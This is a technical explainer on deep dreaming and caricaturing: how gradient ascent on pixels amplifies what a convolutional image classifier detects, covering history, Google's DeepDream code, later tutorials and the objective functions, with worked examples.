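# Deep dreaming and caricaturing: amplifying what a neural network detects in a photograph

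## What are deep dreaming and caricaturing?

Deep dreaming alters a photograph using a neural network that has learned to recognize images. A program picks part of the network, measures how strongly that part responds to the photograph, and makes many small changes to the pixels to increase the response. Patterns appear that a person would not find in the original, such as birds in clouds or towers along a horizon. Caricaturing is a variant that exaggerates the whole combination of responses the photograph already causes.

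Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google, made the first DeepDream pictures in May 2015, and they became famous that summer as a kind of machine-made psychedelic art. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) introduced the technique to the public as a simple way to inspect neural networks that even their builders understood poorly.

### Layers, neurons and channels

The networks used here are image classifiers, which take in a photograph as three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue) and output a probability for each label on a fixed list. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used a typical classifier that had learned 1,000 labels from 1.2 million images. A classifier has layers between the pixels and the labels, usually 10 to 30 according to Mordvintsev and colleagues, and each layer computes its numbers from those of the layer before.

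A neuron, the network's computing unit, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a set of course notes, gives an example with the incoming numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 gets a sum of 0.666, which it outputs unchanged. Another, with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, gets −3.018 and outputs zero. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations vary from one photograph to the next.

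Classifiers of this kind are mostly convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the result as a cube of activations, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the filter. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" for a whole filter, while others use it for one filter at one position. Here, a neuron is one filter at one image position, and a channel is the same filter at all positions. Raising a single neuron's activation changes one patch of the picture, while raising a channel's activations can change the picture anywhere.

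A neuron in the first layer draws on a small patch of pixels. Deeper neurons combine the outputs of many earlier ones, so they draw on a larger area. In AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, this area is 11 pixels across in the first convolutional layer, 51 in the second and 163 in the fifth (Mahendran and Vedaldi, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, 2016). Deeper neurons also detect more complex features. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows that the features in GoogLeNet, the Google classifier behind many of the DeepDream pictures, progress from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects. Neurons in the last few layers respond to things as complex as entire buildings or trees.

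Individual neurons are harder to interpret than this progression suggests. Mahendran and Vedaldi drew the preferred patterns of the first few filters in each convolutional layer of another classifier, deliberately not selecting the readable ones. The first layer gave colored edges and blobs, as expected. Some patterns from the deeper layers resembled objects or parts of objects, but most were hard to name.

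### Changing the pixels instead of the weights

During training, a program shows the network labeled images and measures the error in its answers. For each weight it then computes how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. This list of numbers is the gradient, and the method of computing it, which works backwards from the output through the layers, is back-propagation. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the error:

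θ ← θ − η ∇θ L

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the error and η for a small step size. The images stay as they are.

Deep dreaming reverses the roles. The weights are now frozen. The program carries back-propagation one stage further, past the first layer to the pixels, and obtains a number for each color value of each pixel: how much a chosen activation would change if that value rose slightly. Then it changes the picture:

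x ← x + η ∇ₓ a(x)

The image is x and the chosen activation is a(x). The sign is a plus because the goal is to increase the activation. For a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient has 150,528 entries, one for each number in the image. Google Arts & Culture quotes Mordvintsev's description of the method: "we can make this layer fire stronger by back-propagating to the input image."

The first neuron in Feucht and Bau's example shows the arithmetic if we treat its three inputs as pixels. Its output is a weighted sum, so its gradient is its weights, which are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. With a step size of 0.1, the pixels move from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.234, 0.398 and 0.701, and the activation rises from 0.666 to about 0.780. The third pixel changes most because it has the largest weight. The other neuron's weighted sum is far below zero, so slightly changing any pixel leaves its output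 at zero. Its gradient is therefore also zero, and the update leaves the pixels unchanged. In a real network, the gradient passes through many layers and depends on the current image, so the program recomputes it after every step.

The general technique is activation maximization: changing an input by gradient ascent so that a chosen activation rises, with the weights frozen. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the term and wrote the goal as

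x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

This is the input that activates the neuron most among all inputs of a given size ρ. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, gives the same definition without the condition on size. Some limit is necessary in practice, because doubling the values of the three pixels in the example above doubles the activation but reveals nothing about what the neuron detects.

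Gradient ascent may not find x*. It stops when small changes no longer increase the neuron's activation, and where it stops can depend on where it started. Starting from a photograph may therefore produce a different picture than starting from random pixels, even with the same neuron and network.

### From activation maximization to DeepDream

The idea is older than its name. Mahendran and Vedaldi trace it to work on early neural networks in the 1980s, including a 1989 paper by Linden and Kindermann on running multilayer networks in reverse. Erhan and colleagues tried it on small networks trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For each neuron, they started from nine different sets of random pixels, and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. They acknowledged that this might be specific to the networks they tested.

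Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a large classifier of photographs. Their network had learned from labeled images, so they knew which output neuron stood for which class and could raise the score of one class at a time. According to their paper, they started from an image of zeros, though Mahendran and Vedaldi describe the starting image as random noise. Each resulting picture combined several aspects of a class's appearance.

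In the same paper, Simonyan and colleagues also computed the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels of a real photograph and drew the size of the gradient as a map. Bright areas marked the pixels whose change would affect the score most. This is an early attribution map, a heatmap of the image regions that contribute to a response. A dreaming program that starts from the same photograph and raises the same class score uses the same gradient in its first step, but it adds the gradient to the photograph and then computes the next one. Because of this shared gradient, Mahendran and Vedaldi count the map as the first version of caricaturing.

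Mordvintsev worked on SafeSearch, Google's filter for spam and pornography, and studied neural networks on the side. Miller's *DeepDream*, adapted from his book on art and machines, dates the breakthrough to shortly after midnight on May 18, 2015, in Mordvintsev's apartment in Zurich. The first photograph showed a cat and a beagle. Mordvintsev fed only the part with the cat into a network trained on ImageNet, a collection that includes 118 breeds of dog, and amplified the activity partway through the layers. The cat gained a second pair of eyes on its head, more eyes on its haunches, and dog-like features all over its body. He posted the pictures on an internal Google site while it was still afternoon in California, and they spread through the company.

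Erhan and colleagues held a network's connections fixed while changing the image in 2009, as did Simonyan and colleagues in 2013, so Miller gives Mordvintsev too much credit when he attributes the idea to him. Deep dreaming went further by starting from an ordinary photograph, amplifying whatever the network detected in it, and keeping the altered picture as the result.

In a Google post of June 18, 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues described starting from random noise and changing it to raise a network's response for "banana", much as earlier researchers had done. They then gave the network a photograph without choosing a target object, picked a layer, and enhanced whatever that layer had detected. They summarized the instruction as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first change makes it look more like one. The layer then responds more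 strongly, and the next change builds on the last. The researchers called the technique Inceptionism, after the network's Inception architecture.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released the code on July 1 in the post *DeepDream*. Users could supply an image and choose which layers to enhance, the number of iterations and the amount of zoom. The three asked people to tag their results #deepdream. According to Artnome (2018), a site about art and technology, the pictures were all over social media for a month or so, and apps soon offered the effect with one click. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, trace both a small art movement and continued research into what individual neurons detect back to the release.

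### One name for several procedures

People use the name "deep dream" for different things. The official tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, uses DeepDream for the procedure most people know, which passes an image through the network, computes a gradient for a layer, and modifies the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi report that "deep dream" is sometimes used for activation maximization in general, including the class images of Simonyan and colleagues, which did not start from a photograph. They call the version that starts from a photograph "caricaturization". The Google post added to the confusion, because one of its captions uses "dreams" for images generated purely from random noise.

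*Feature Visualization* (2017) uses the term in a third way. Its "DeepDream objective" means raising the activity of an entire layer at once, and does not specify the starting image. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), a later attempt to explain a network's response to one photograph, does not use the term for its own method and distinguishes "image-seeded" from "noise-seeded" visualization.

The starting image is the more useful dividing line, and the terms below follow it.

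| Starting image | What the program raises | Names in the literature | Term here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or blank pixels | A neuron, channel, layer or class score | "Activation maximization" (Erhan and colleagues); "deep dream" (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | Activation maximization from a noise start, or from a blank image |
| A photograph | A chosen neuron, channel or layer | "Inceptionism", then "DeepDream" (Mordvintsev and colleagues) | Deep dreaming |
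| A photograph | The combination of activations that the photograph already causes | "Caricaturization" (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | Caricaturing |

Activation maximization is the general technique, and deep dreaming is the form that starts from a seed photograph. Caricaturing is a form of deep dreaming. The two overlap in practice, since the 2015 method of enhancing whatever a layer has detected also exaggerates a pattern already present in the activations. "DeepDream", written as one word, refers to Google's program. Feature visualization is the broader practice of making images that show what part of a network responds to, whatever the starting point.

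### Two questions about a neuron

A person studying a network can use activation maximization from noise to investigate what a neuron responds to in general. Simonyan and colleagues produced class images of this kind and stress that such an image is not specific to any one photograph.

The other question is what the neuron responded to in this photograph, which people ask when they want to know why a classifier got a picture wrong. *Feature Accentuation* illustrates the difficulty with a photograph of an iguana that raises the scores of several classes at once. An attribution map marks the region that mattered for each class, but two classes may depend on the same region for different reasons. An image synthesized from noise shows what would raise each class's score, but the viewer has to guess how that relates to the iguana. Deep dreaming starts from the photograph itself, so it seems like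 a natural way to connect what raises each class's score with what is in the photograph, provided that the patterns it adds are related to what the network detected in the original.

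## How does the program change the photograph, step by step?

Google released the code in July 2015 as a notebook, a document that mixes explanations with code the reader can run. It is titled *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, after the software library that runs the network. One short function, `make_step`, changes the pixels once, and another, `deepdream`, calls it ten times at each of four image sizes, for 40 changes in all. The example photograph shows clouds and measures 1,024 by 575 pixels. Unless the user picks another layer, the program amplifies inception_4c/output, in the middle of GoogLeNet. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* later recommended layer 4c as the best place to start exploring the network, and its examples from that layer include channels for palm trees, wheels and houses.

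Before changing the photograph, the program subtracts the average color of the training images from every pixel (104 for blue, 116 for green and 122 for red), because the network learned from images in that form. It also turns on Caffe's `force_backward` option, because Caffe does not normally back-propagate as far as the pixels.

### The operations in one step

The program begins each step by shifting the whole picture horizontally and vertically. For each direction, it picks a random whole number of pixels between −32 and 32. Pixels that leave at one edge reappear at the opposite edge.

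This random shift, or jitter, counteracts a flaw in the gradient. Many networks skip positions when they apply a filter, or keep only the largest activation in each small block of positions (pooling). According to *Feature Visualization*, each of these operations leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The checkerboard comes from the network's grid, not the photograph. Without the shift, every step would add the checkerboard to the same pixels, and fine noise would build up. The shift moves the checkerboard to different pixels each time, so its contributions partly cancel, while a pattern that the network detects in any position keeps growing.

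Mahendran and Vedaldi, who credit Google with the idea of jitter, compared results with and without it for AlexNet's "tree frog" output neuron. Jitter gave larger and crisper structures. The images were synthesized for one class, so the comparison supports using jitter on photographs only indirectly. The images in *Feature Visualization* needed stronger random changes. Each step shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and changed its size by up to 5 percent, then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

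After the shift, the program does a forward pass, running the picture through the network only as far as the chosen layer. The later layers never run, so the label the network would have given the photograph doesn't affect the result. The picture can be any size. GoogLeNet was trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, but its filters can process a larger picture by covering more positions.

The backward pass then works out how to change the pixels. It needs a starting number for every neuron in the chosen layer, which sets how much that neuron counts. If dᵢ is the starting number for neuron i and aᵢ is its activation, the pass computes

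g = Σᵢ dᵢ ∇ₓ aᵢ(x)

The result, g, is the gradient for the pixels. By default the program uses each neuron's own activation as its starting number, so the neurons that already respond most strongly get the most weight.

The program adds a scaled copy of g to the picture and reverses the shift. Without the reversal, the shifts would accumulate over the steps and the picture would no longer line up with the photograph. The two must line up because the program later subtracts the photograph from the picture to isolate what it has added.

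Last, the program clips the color values, setting any below 0 to 0 and any above 255 to 255, because a screen cannot show values outside that range. Clipping also limits the size of the values, as activation maximization requires. If a user turns clipping off, the notebook rescales the contrast before displaying the picture.

### How far each step moves the pixels

The scaled copy of g follows this rule:

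x ← x + 1.5 × g / mean|g|

Mean|g| is the average size of the entries in g, ignoring their signs. Suppose a picture had only four color values, with the gradient 0.002, −0.001, 0.005 and 0. The average size is 0.002, so the program multiplies every entry by 750. The four values change by 1.5, −0.75, 3.75 and 0. Ignoring signs, the average change is 1.5 gray levels on a scale of 0 to 255. If every entry in the gradient were a thousand times smaller, the multiplier would be a thousand times larger and the picture would change by the same amounts.

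Mordvintsev wrote a second notebook for Google's TensorFlow library in 2016, which izgzhen (2018) reposted as *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*. According to a comment in its code, normalizing should allow the same step size to work for different layers and networks. Without normalization, a user would have to find a new step size for each layer, because one that was too small would leave the photograph almost unchanged and one that was too large would wreck it in a few steps.

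Ten steps can therefore change the color values by at most 15 gray levels on average. The actual average is lower when one step partly undoes another or when clipping reduces a change. Single pixels can change by much more than the average, as the third value in the example shows. Since the changes carry over from each size to the next, the limit on the average change after all four sizes is about 60 gray levels.

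None of these limits depends on how strongly the network responded to the original photograph. A photograph of empty sky that a layer barely reacts to changes by the same average amount per step as a photograph of a dog that a layer reacts to strongly, so a vivid result is not evidence that the network responded strongly to the original. Within a single picture, the gradient still determines where most of the change goes.

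The rule fails when the gradient is zero everywhere, because the program then divides zero by zero. This would be unusual with the default target, but it could well happen when the target is a single channel that does not respond to the photograph at all.

### Aiming at one channel

To amplify one channel, a user changes the starting numbers for the backward pass. In a later version of *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a small replaceable function fills them in. The notebook invites readers to select a subset of activations but leaves the code to them. For channel number c, it takes three lines:

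```
def objective_channel(dst):
    dst.diff[:] = 0       # every neuron in the layer counts for nothing
    dst.diff[0, c] = 1    # except channel c, at all positions
```

Caffe stores the starting numbers in `dst.diff`, whose first index picks the image; here there is only one image. With these numbers, the sum for g contains only the neurons of channel c, each with equal weight, so the step raises the channel's total activation.

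Raising the channel's average instead of its total gives the same picture. The average is the total divided by the number of positions, so its gradient is smaller by that factor, and normalization cancels the difference. The text of izgzhen's copy describes maximizing a sum while its code computes a mean, which is harmless for this reason. In that copy's example, raising channel 139 of a layer slightly deeper than 4c fills a photograph with flowers.

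To amplify a single neuron, the last line must also change to `dst.diff[0, c, y, x] = 1`, where y and x give the neuron's position in the layer's grid. *deepdraw mixing classes*, an adaptation of Google's code, also starts the backward pass with a single 1 among zeros, but puts the 1 at a neuron that stands for a whole class. It draws a gibbon and a poncho into one image by amplifying each class's neuron in turn, around a different point in the image.

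The program can increase a channel's total by raising its response at any position. If a channel has 1,000 positions and responds at three of them, the program can strengthen those three responses or slightly raise many others. The finished picture may therefore contain dozens of copies of a pattern, none of them where the channel first responded. Targeting one position prevents this. *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016) uses a single point for this reason, to get an image that matches the area one neuron covers.

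In images made from noise, the choice between a channel and a single neuron affects how readable the result is. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows that channel images from an early layer look like tilings, because each neuron covers only a small area and the pattern repeats across the picture. In layer 4c, the features are complex enough that the image for a single neuron is often more helpful.

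Google's default settings suit a layer or a channel better than a single neuron. The step size sets the average change per pixel over the whole picture, including pixels that don't affect the neuron. A neuron in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer covers 163 by 163 pixels, which is 4.5 percent of a photograph of 1,024 by 575 pixels. For the change to average the default 1.5 gray levels over the whole picture, it has to average about 33 inside that patch. A few such steps would push many pixels to pure black or full brightness, so the user needs a much smaller step size.

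Jitter also causes a problem when the target is a single neuron. The neuron stays at its position in the grid while the photograph moves, so each step works on a slightly different part of the photograph, up to 32 pixels away in each direction. This does not matter for a channel, which has neurons at every position in the grid. Amplifying a neuron's response to one particular eye or wheel requires reducing the jitter or moving the target along with the photograph.

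It also matters whether the program reads the activations before or after ReLU, the function that replaces negative sums with zero. *Peeking inside Convnets* reports that when the program starts from a blank image, the gradient is usually zero at first. It fixes this with a "leaky" ReLU, which lets a small part of a negative sum through. izgzhen's copy reads the sums before ReLU instead.

A channel usually responds at only some positions in a photograph. If the program reads the channel after ReLU, the inactive positions have no gradient, so the first step strengthens only the responses that the photograph already causes. If it reads the sums before ReLU, it also raises the inactive positions from the start and can build the pattern where the channel detected nothing. This distinction becomes less clear after a few steps, because neighboring neurons share pixels and strengthening one can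 activate the next.

### Working from small to large

Running the steps only at full size gives poor pictures. The TensorFlow tutorial lists three faults in its first attempt, which used a single size: the output is noisy, its resolution is low, and all the patterns have about the same scale. The scale barely varies because each neuron covers a fixed number of pixels, whatever the size of the photograph. On a large photograph, amplifying a neuron that detects dog faces can only produce dog faces that are small relative to the picture.

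The program gets around this by shrinking the photograph, so that the same neuron covers a larger share of the scene. Whatever the neuron adds then grows when the program enlarges the picture again. In the notebook, these sizes are called octaves, after the musical interval that doubles a frequency, although each size is only 1.4 times the one before.

The program divides the photograph's full size by 1.4 three times, so a width of 1,024 pixels becomes about 731, then 522, then 373. It works through these sizes from the smallest to the largest, taking ten steps at each.

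| Size of the picture (pixels) | Share of the width that a 163-pixel area covers | Final width of a pattern painted 40 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 373 × 210 | 44% | 110 pixels |
| 522 × 294 | 31% | 78 pixels |
| 731 × 411 | 22% | 56 pixels |
| 1,024 × 575 | 16% | 40 pixels |

The program enlarges a pattern from the smallest size three times, by a factor of 1.4 each time, so the pattern ends up about 2.7 times as wide. An eye 40 pixels across becomes about 110 pixels across. At the later sizes, the program can then add smaller patterns inside and around it, such as fur around the eye.

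Steps at the smaller sizes also take less computation. The smallest picture has less than a seventh as many pixels as the full one, and all 40 steps together process about as many pixels as 19 steps at full size.

Shrinking a photograph and then enlarging it leaves it blurred, so the notebook enlarges only the detail it has added. After the ten steps at one size, it isolates this detail by subtracting the photograph at that size from the altered picture. It then enlarges the detail by a factor of 1.4, adds it to a sharp copy of the photograph at the next size, and takes the next ten steps. The original cloud edges therefore stay as sharp as each size allows, except where the steps have altered them.

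The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
STEP(picture):
    dx, dy  = two random whole numbers from -32 to 32
    picture = shift picture by (dx, dy), wrapping at the edges
    a       = forward pass from picture to the chosen layer
    d       = starting numbers      # a itself, or 1 for one channel and 0 elsewhere
    g       = backward pass from d to the pixels
    picture = picture + 1.5 * g / mean(|g|)
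    picture = shift picture by (-dx, -dy)
    return picture, with every value clipped to 0-255

DREAM(photograph):
    detail = 0
    for width in 373, 522, 731, 1024:
        base    = photograph resized to width
        picture = base + (detail resized to width)
        repeat 10 times: picture = STEP(picture)
        detail  = picture - base
    return picture
```

*Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016), an example for the Keras library, processes the picture at three sizes, from smallest to largest, and prints a score that rises with the activations in four layers. In its printed log, the score climbs from 0.45 to 5.69 in 20 steps at the smallest size. It drops to 1.11 after the first enlargement, then climbs to 8.30. After the second enlargement it drops to 1.27, then climbs to 9.10 in the final 20 steps. The drops probably occur because the enlarged patterns are blurrier and no longer the size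 that the filters detect best. The large shapes from the smallest size remain visible, but much of the final score comes from what the program painted at full size.

### Feeding the output back in

The notebook also contains a loop that turns one photograph into an animation. It runs the whole procedure, saves the result as a frame, cuts 2.5 percent off each side, and enlarges the rest to the original size. That picture becomes the input for the next run. By default, the loop makes 100 frames, with 40 steps for each.

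Each run now treats the previous output as the photograph. The limit of about 60 gray levels applies to each run separately, so the total change over the animation has no such limit. Patterns grow by about 5 percent from one frame to the next.

Repeated zooming soon pushes most of the original photograph out of the frame. After 29 zooms, the frame covers an area that was 231 pixels wide in the original, out of 1,024. By the hundredth frame, that area is only about 6 pixels wide, and almost everything on the screen is detail that the program has added, enlarged and altered again. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* warns that the starting image becomes irrelevant after some time and that random noise works just as well. Mordvintsev and colleagues used this kind of loop for the noise-based "dreams" in their June 2015 post.

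A late frame can therefore show only which patterns the procedure tends to produce with that network and layer, not how the network responded to the photograph. According to the notebook, some patterns turn up more often than others, as if many different pictures ended up with the same few results.

### What later tutorials changed

Many people now learn deep dreaming from the TensorFlow or Keras tutorial instead of the original notebook. Both tutorials use InceptionV3, a later network in the same family as the notebook's, and change the procedure in ways that affect the picture.

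| | Google's notebook (2015) | TensorFlow tutorial | Keras example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default layers | inception_4c/output | mixed3 and mixed5 | mixed4 to mixed7 |
| Random shift | Up to 32 pixels | Only in the version for large images, up to 512 pixels | None |
| Divides the gradient by | Its average size | Its standard deviation | Its average size |
| Step size in gray levels | 1.5 | About 1.3 | About 1.3 |
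| Image sizes | 4, each 1.4 times the last | 5, each 1.3 times the last | 3, each 1.4 times the last |
| Steps at each size | 10 | 50, or 100 in the version for large images | 20 |
| Clipping | After every step | After every step | Only when saving the picture |

Both tutorials store color values on a scale from −1 to 1, so their step size of 0.01 is about 1.3 gray levels, close to 1.5. The number of steps makes a bigger difference. With the Keras settings, pixels can move by about 25 gray levels on average at each size. With the TensorFlow settings, they can move by about 64 at each of five sizes. That total exceeds the full range from black to white, so in practice only clipping limits the change.

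The TensorFlow tutorial divides the gradient by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the gradient's entries spread around their mean. The standard deviation gives more weight to large entries than the average size does, so dividing by it produces smaller changes when the gradient is concentrated in one place. For the neuron that covers 4.5 percent of the photograph, the change inside the patch would be about 6 gray levels per step instead of 33, assuming the gradient is about equally strong throughout the patch. The tutorial also adds a tiny number to the divisor, and the Keras example sets a minimum for it, so that a gradient of zero leaves the picture unchanged instead of ruining it.

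The TensorFlow tutorial uses jitter for a different purpose, to prevent visible seams between tiles. A large picture may need more memory than a graphics processor has, so the program computes the gradient separately for square tiles of 512 pixels, and random shifts move the boundaries between them at every step. The tutorial's simpler version works on the whole picture at once without shifting it, so it lacks jitter's protection against checkerboard noise. That may be one reason for the noise in the tutorial's first result.

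The tutorials also treat the photograph's fine detail differently. The TensorFlow code shrinks the photograph to 59 percent of its width, then enlarges the altered picture in steps to 1.69 times the original width without restoring the lost detail. Finally, it shrinks the result to the original size. Some of the difference between its input and output is therefore blurring caused by the resizing, not by the network.

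fchollet does restore the lost detail. The written instructions put this right after each enlargement, but the code first takes the 20 steps and only then adds the detail. At the second and third sizes, the network in the Keras example therefore works on a slightly blurred photograph, whereas Google's original gives it a sharp one at every size. The example has two further safeguards. It ignores the two outermost rows and columns of each layer's grid to avoid artifacts at the border, and it stops early at any size where the score passes 15. The score in the published run never gets above 9.10, so the second safeguard has no effect there.

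## What is amplified: one neuron, a whole layer, or the photograph's own pattern?

The starting numbers for the backward pass act as weights in the gradient, so they determine what the program amplifies. The same loop of small steps can optimize quite different objectives, depending on where these weights come from.

| Objective | Weight of each neuron | Where the weights come from | Do they change during the run? |
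|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 1 for that neuron, 0 for all others | The user | No |
| One channel | 1 at every position in the channel, 0 elsewhere | The user | No |
| Weighted combination | Any number | The user | No |
| Whole layer | Its current activation | The picture at that moment | At every step |
| Guided dreaming | An activation copied from a second image | The guide image | When a different part of the guide matches best |
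| Caricature | Its activation in the original photograph | The original photograph | No |

The weighted combination is the general case of amplifying a neuron or a channel. The *Native Objectives* documentation for Lucent, a library for making such images, describes two versions. The user supplies one number per channel, and the program applies these numbers either at every position or at a single one. Either way, the user has to know beforehand which channels are interesting. The other objectives in the table take their weights from an image.

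### Amplifying a whole layer

*Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* describes Google's default objective as the L2 norm of a layer's activations, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Half the sum of squares is easier to work with:

½‖a(x)‖² = ½ Σᵢ aᵢ(x)²

The gradient of ½‖a(x)‖² is Σᵢ aᵢ(x) ∇ₓ aᵢ(x), so the program starts backpropagation from the activations. The notebook does this in one line, `dst.diff[:] = dst.data`. The gradient of the norm ‖a(x)‖ is the same vector divided by ‖a(x)‖, and the program's normalization removes that factor.

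Squaring favors neurons that already respond strongly. Raising an activation from 10 to 10.1 adds 1.005 to the objective, while raising one from 1 to 1.1 adds only 0.105. Each neuron's weight also rises with its activation, so a neuron whose activation increases at one step has more influence on the next. The bird that grows out of a cloud in the Google post depends on this feedback.

A neuron that outputs zero after ReLU has a weight of zero. If the program instead reads the sums before ReLU, a neuron with a negative sum gets a negative weight. The step then pushes that sum further below zero, because the square of a negative number grows as the number moves away from zero. The program would then exaggerate what the photograph lacks as well as what it contains. This doesn't happen with the notebook's default layer, which comes after ReLU.

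fchollet extends the objective to several layers at once. The Keras example adds up the squared activations in each layer, divides by the number of activations, and multiplies by a coefficient that the user chooses. Without the division, a layer could dominate the picture just by having more neurons.

With the layer-wide objective, the user does not choose a feature and may not learn which neurons produced the result. Google's announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* contrasts DeepDream, which shows only what is "interesting to the network", with images of individual neurons, which show what each one does.

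### Taking the pattern from another image

The default objective tends to produce some patterns more often than others. To get more variety, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* adds a second input called the guide image, in its example a photograph of flowers. The program runs the guide through the network once, up to the layer inception_3b/output, and saves the activations.

At each position in the layer's grid, the activations of all the channels form a list of numbers, or vector. During the dream, the program compares the vector at each position in the current picture with every vector in the guide by taking their dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The guide vector with the largest dot product supplies the weights for that position in the picture.

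Suppose a layer had only two channels, and one spot in the sky had the activations (2, 1). If the guide contained the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 3), the dot products would be 2 and 3, so the program would choose (0, 3). It would then amplify only the second channel at that spot, even though the photograph activated the first channel more strongly. The program tends to choose guide vectors with large entries. Many positions in the sky can match the same petal, so the program does not reproduce the layout of the flowers.

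The program repeats the comparison at every step, so a position may switch from one guide vector to another. But the weights always come from the guide and do not grow with the picture's own activations. Using a guide gives the user some control over the style of the result without training a new network.

### Exaggerating the photograph's own pattern

A photograph can also serve as its own guide, with each position matched to itself. This is essentially the caricature objective of Mahendran and Vedaldi. They write Φ(x) for the activations that an image x causes in the chosen layer and x₀ for the original photograph. Before changing anything, the program computes

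Φ₀ = max{0, Φ(x₀)}

which keeps the positive activations and replaces the negative ones with zero. Starting from x₀, it then changes x to maximize

⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩ / ‖Φ₀‖² − R₁(x) − R₂(x)

The angle brackets stand for the dot product over the whole layer, and R₁ and R₂ are regularizers. The gradient of the first term is Σᵢ Φ₀ᵢ ∇ₓ Φᵢ(x) / ‖Φ₀‖². The program saves Φ₀ before the first step, so each neuron's weight in this sum stays the same however much the picture changes. A neuron that responded twice as strongly as another to the photograph has twice the weight at every step.

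Neurons that were inactive in the photograph have a weight of zero, so the program neither activates nor suppresses them directly. They can still become active when the picture changes to activate other neurons. Replacing negative values with zero also prevents the negative weights that the layer-wide objective can produce when it is applied before ReLU.

Dividing by ‖Φ₀‖² makes the first term equal 1 at the start for any layer and any photograph. If it later reaches 2, the weighted sum of the activations has doubled. Mahendran and Vedaldi also scale the regularizers to be around 1 for a reasonable image, because otherwise they would have to rebalance the terms for each kind of network or layer. R₁ penalizes extreme color values and sets a hard limit on them, and R₂ penalizes differences between neighboring pixels. Neither measures how far the picture has moved from the photograph, so only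 the starting point and the saved weights tie the caricature to it.

If the layer comes after ReLU, the layer-wide objective and the caricature have the same weights at the first step, apart from the constant divisor. Without regularizers, one normalized step would produce the same picture with either objective. The weights differ from the second step on because the layer-wide objective uses the new activations, while the caricature still uses the old ones.

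Saved weights also make the caricature harder to combine with Google's other tricks. Each weight belongs to one position in the layer's grid, so if the program shifts the photograph by 32 pixels, it must shift the weights too. It must also recompute them for each image size, because the grid's size changes with the picture's. The layer-wide objective avoids both problems because the program takes its weights from the picture after each shift.

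### How one neuron can switch off another

An invented example shows what difference the fixed weights make. In it, two neurons each compute a weighted sum of the pixels. Each neuron's weights form a template whose squared entries add up to 1, and the dot product of the two templates is −0.5. Adding some of neuron 1's template to the picture therefore raises neuron 1's output and lowers neuron 2's by half as much.

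The photograph activates the neurons at (2, 1), and each step adds 0.5 times the gradient. With the weights d₁ and d₂, one step changes the activations as follows:

change in a₁ = 0.5 × (d₁ − 0.5 d₂)

change in a₂ = 0.5 × (d₂ − 0.5 d₁)

Amplifying neuron 1 alone uses the weights 1 and 0, so each step adds 0.5 to neuron 1 and subtracts 0.25 from neuron 2. The caricature uses the weights 2 and 1 throughout, so each step adds 0.5 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.75 to neuron 1 and 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0 to neuron 2. The example leaves out the regularizers and the division by ‖Φ₀‖², which is 5 here. With the division, the caricature would need 20 steps to get as far as it does here in four.

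The layer-wide objective starts with the same weights as the caricature and reaches (2.75, 1) after the first step. These values become its weights for the second step, which adds 0.5 × (2.75 − 0.5) = 1.125 to neuron 1 and changes neuron 2 by 0.5 × (1 − 1.375) = −0.1875.

| After step | Neuron 1 alone | Caricature | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 1 | (2.5, 0.75) | (2.75, 1) | (2.75, 1) |
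| 2 | (3, 0.5) | (3.5, 1) | (3.88, 0.81) |
| 3 | (3.5, 0.25) | (4.25, 1) | (5.61, 0.25) |
| 4 | (4, 0) | (5, 1) | (8.35, −1.03) |

With the layer-wide objective, neuron 2's sum becomes negative, and ReLU turns it into zero. Neuron 2 then has no weight in the objective, and each further step pushes its sum lower. The final picture activates only one of the two neurons that the photograph activated.

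The layer-wide objective also moves the picture further in four steps, but this does not explain the difference. After eight steps the caricature reaches (8, 1), where neuron 1 is almost as high as in the last column and neuron 2 is still at its original level. Amplifying neuron 1 alone takes 12 steps to bring it to 8, and by then neuron 2 has fallen to −2.

The weaker neuron's activation can fall even with fixed weights. In this example, neuron 2 falls whenever neuron 1 has more than twice its weight, and the photograph starts exactly at that limit. If it started at (3, 1), the caricature would lower neuron 2 by 0.25 per step, bringing it to zero after four steps. The layer-wide objective would bring it to zero at the third. If the templates did not overlap, and so did not compete, both objectives would keep the activations in their original ratio of 2 to 1. When they do compete, self-updating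 weights increase the stronger neuron's advantage more than fixed weights do.

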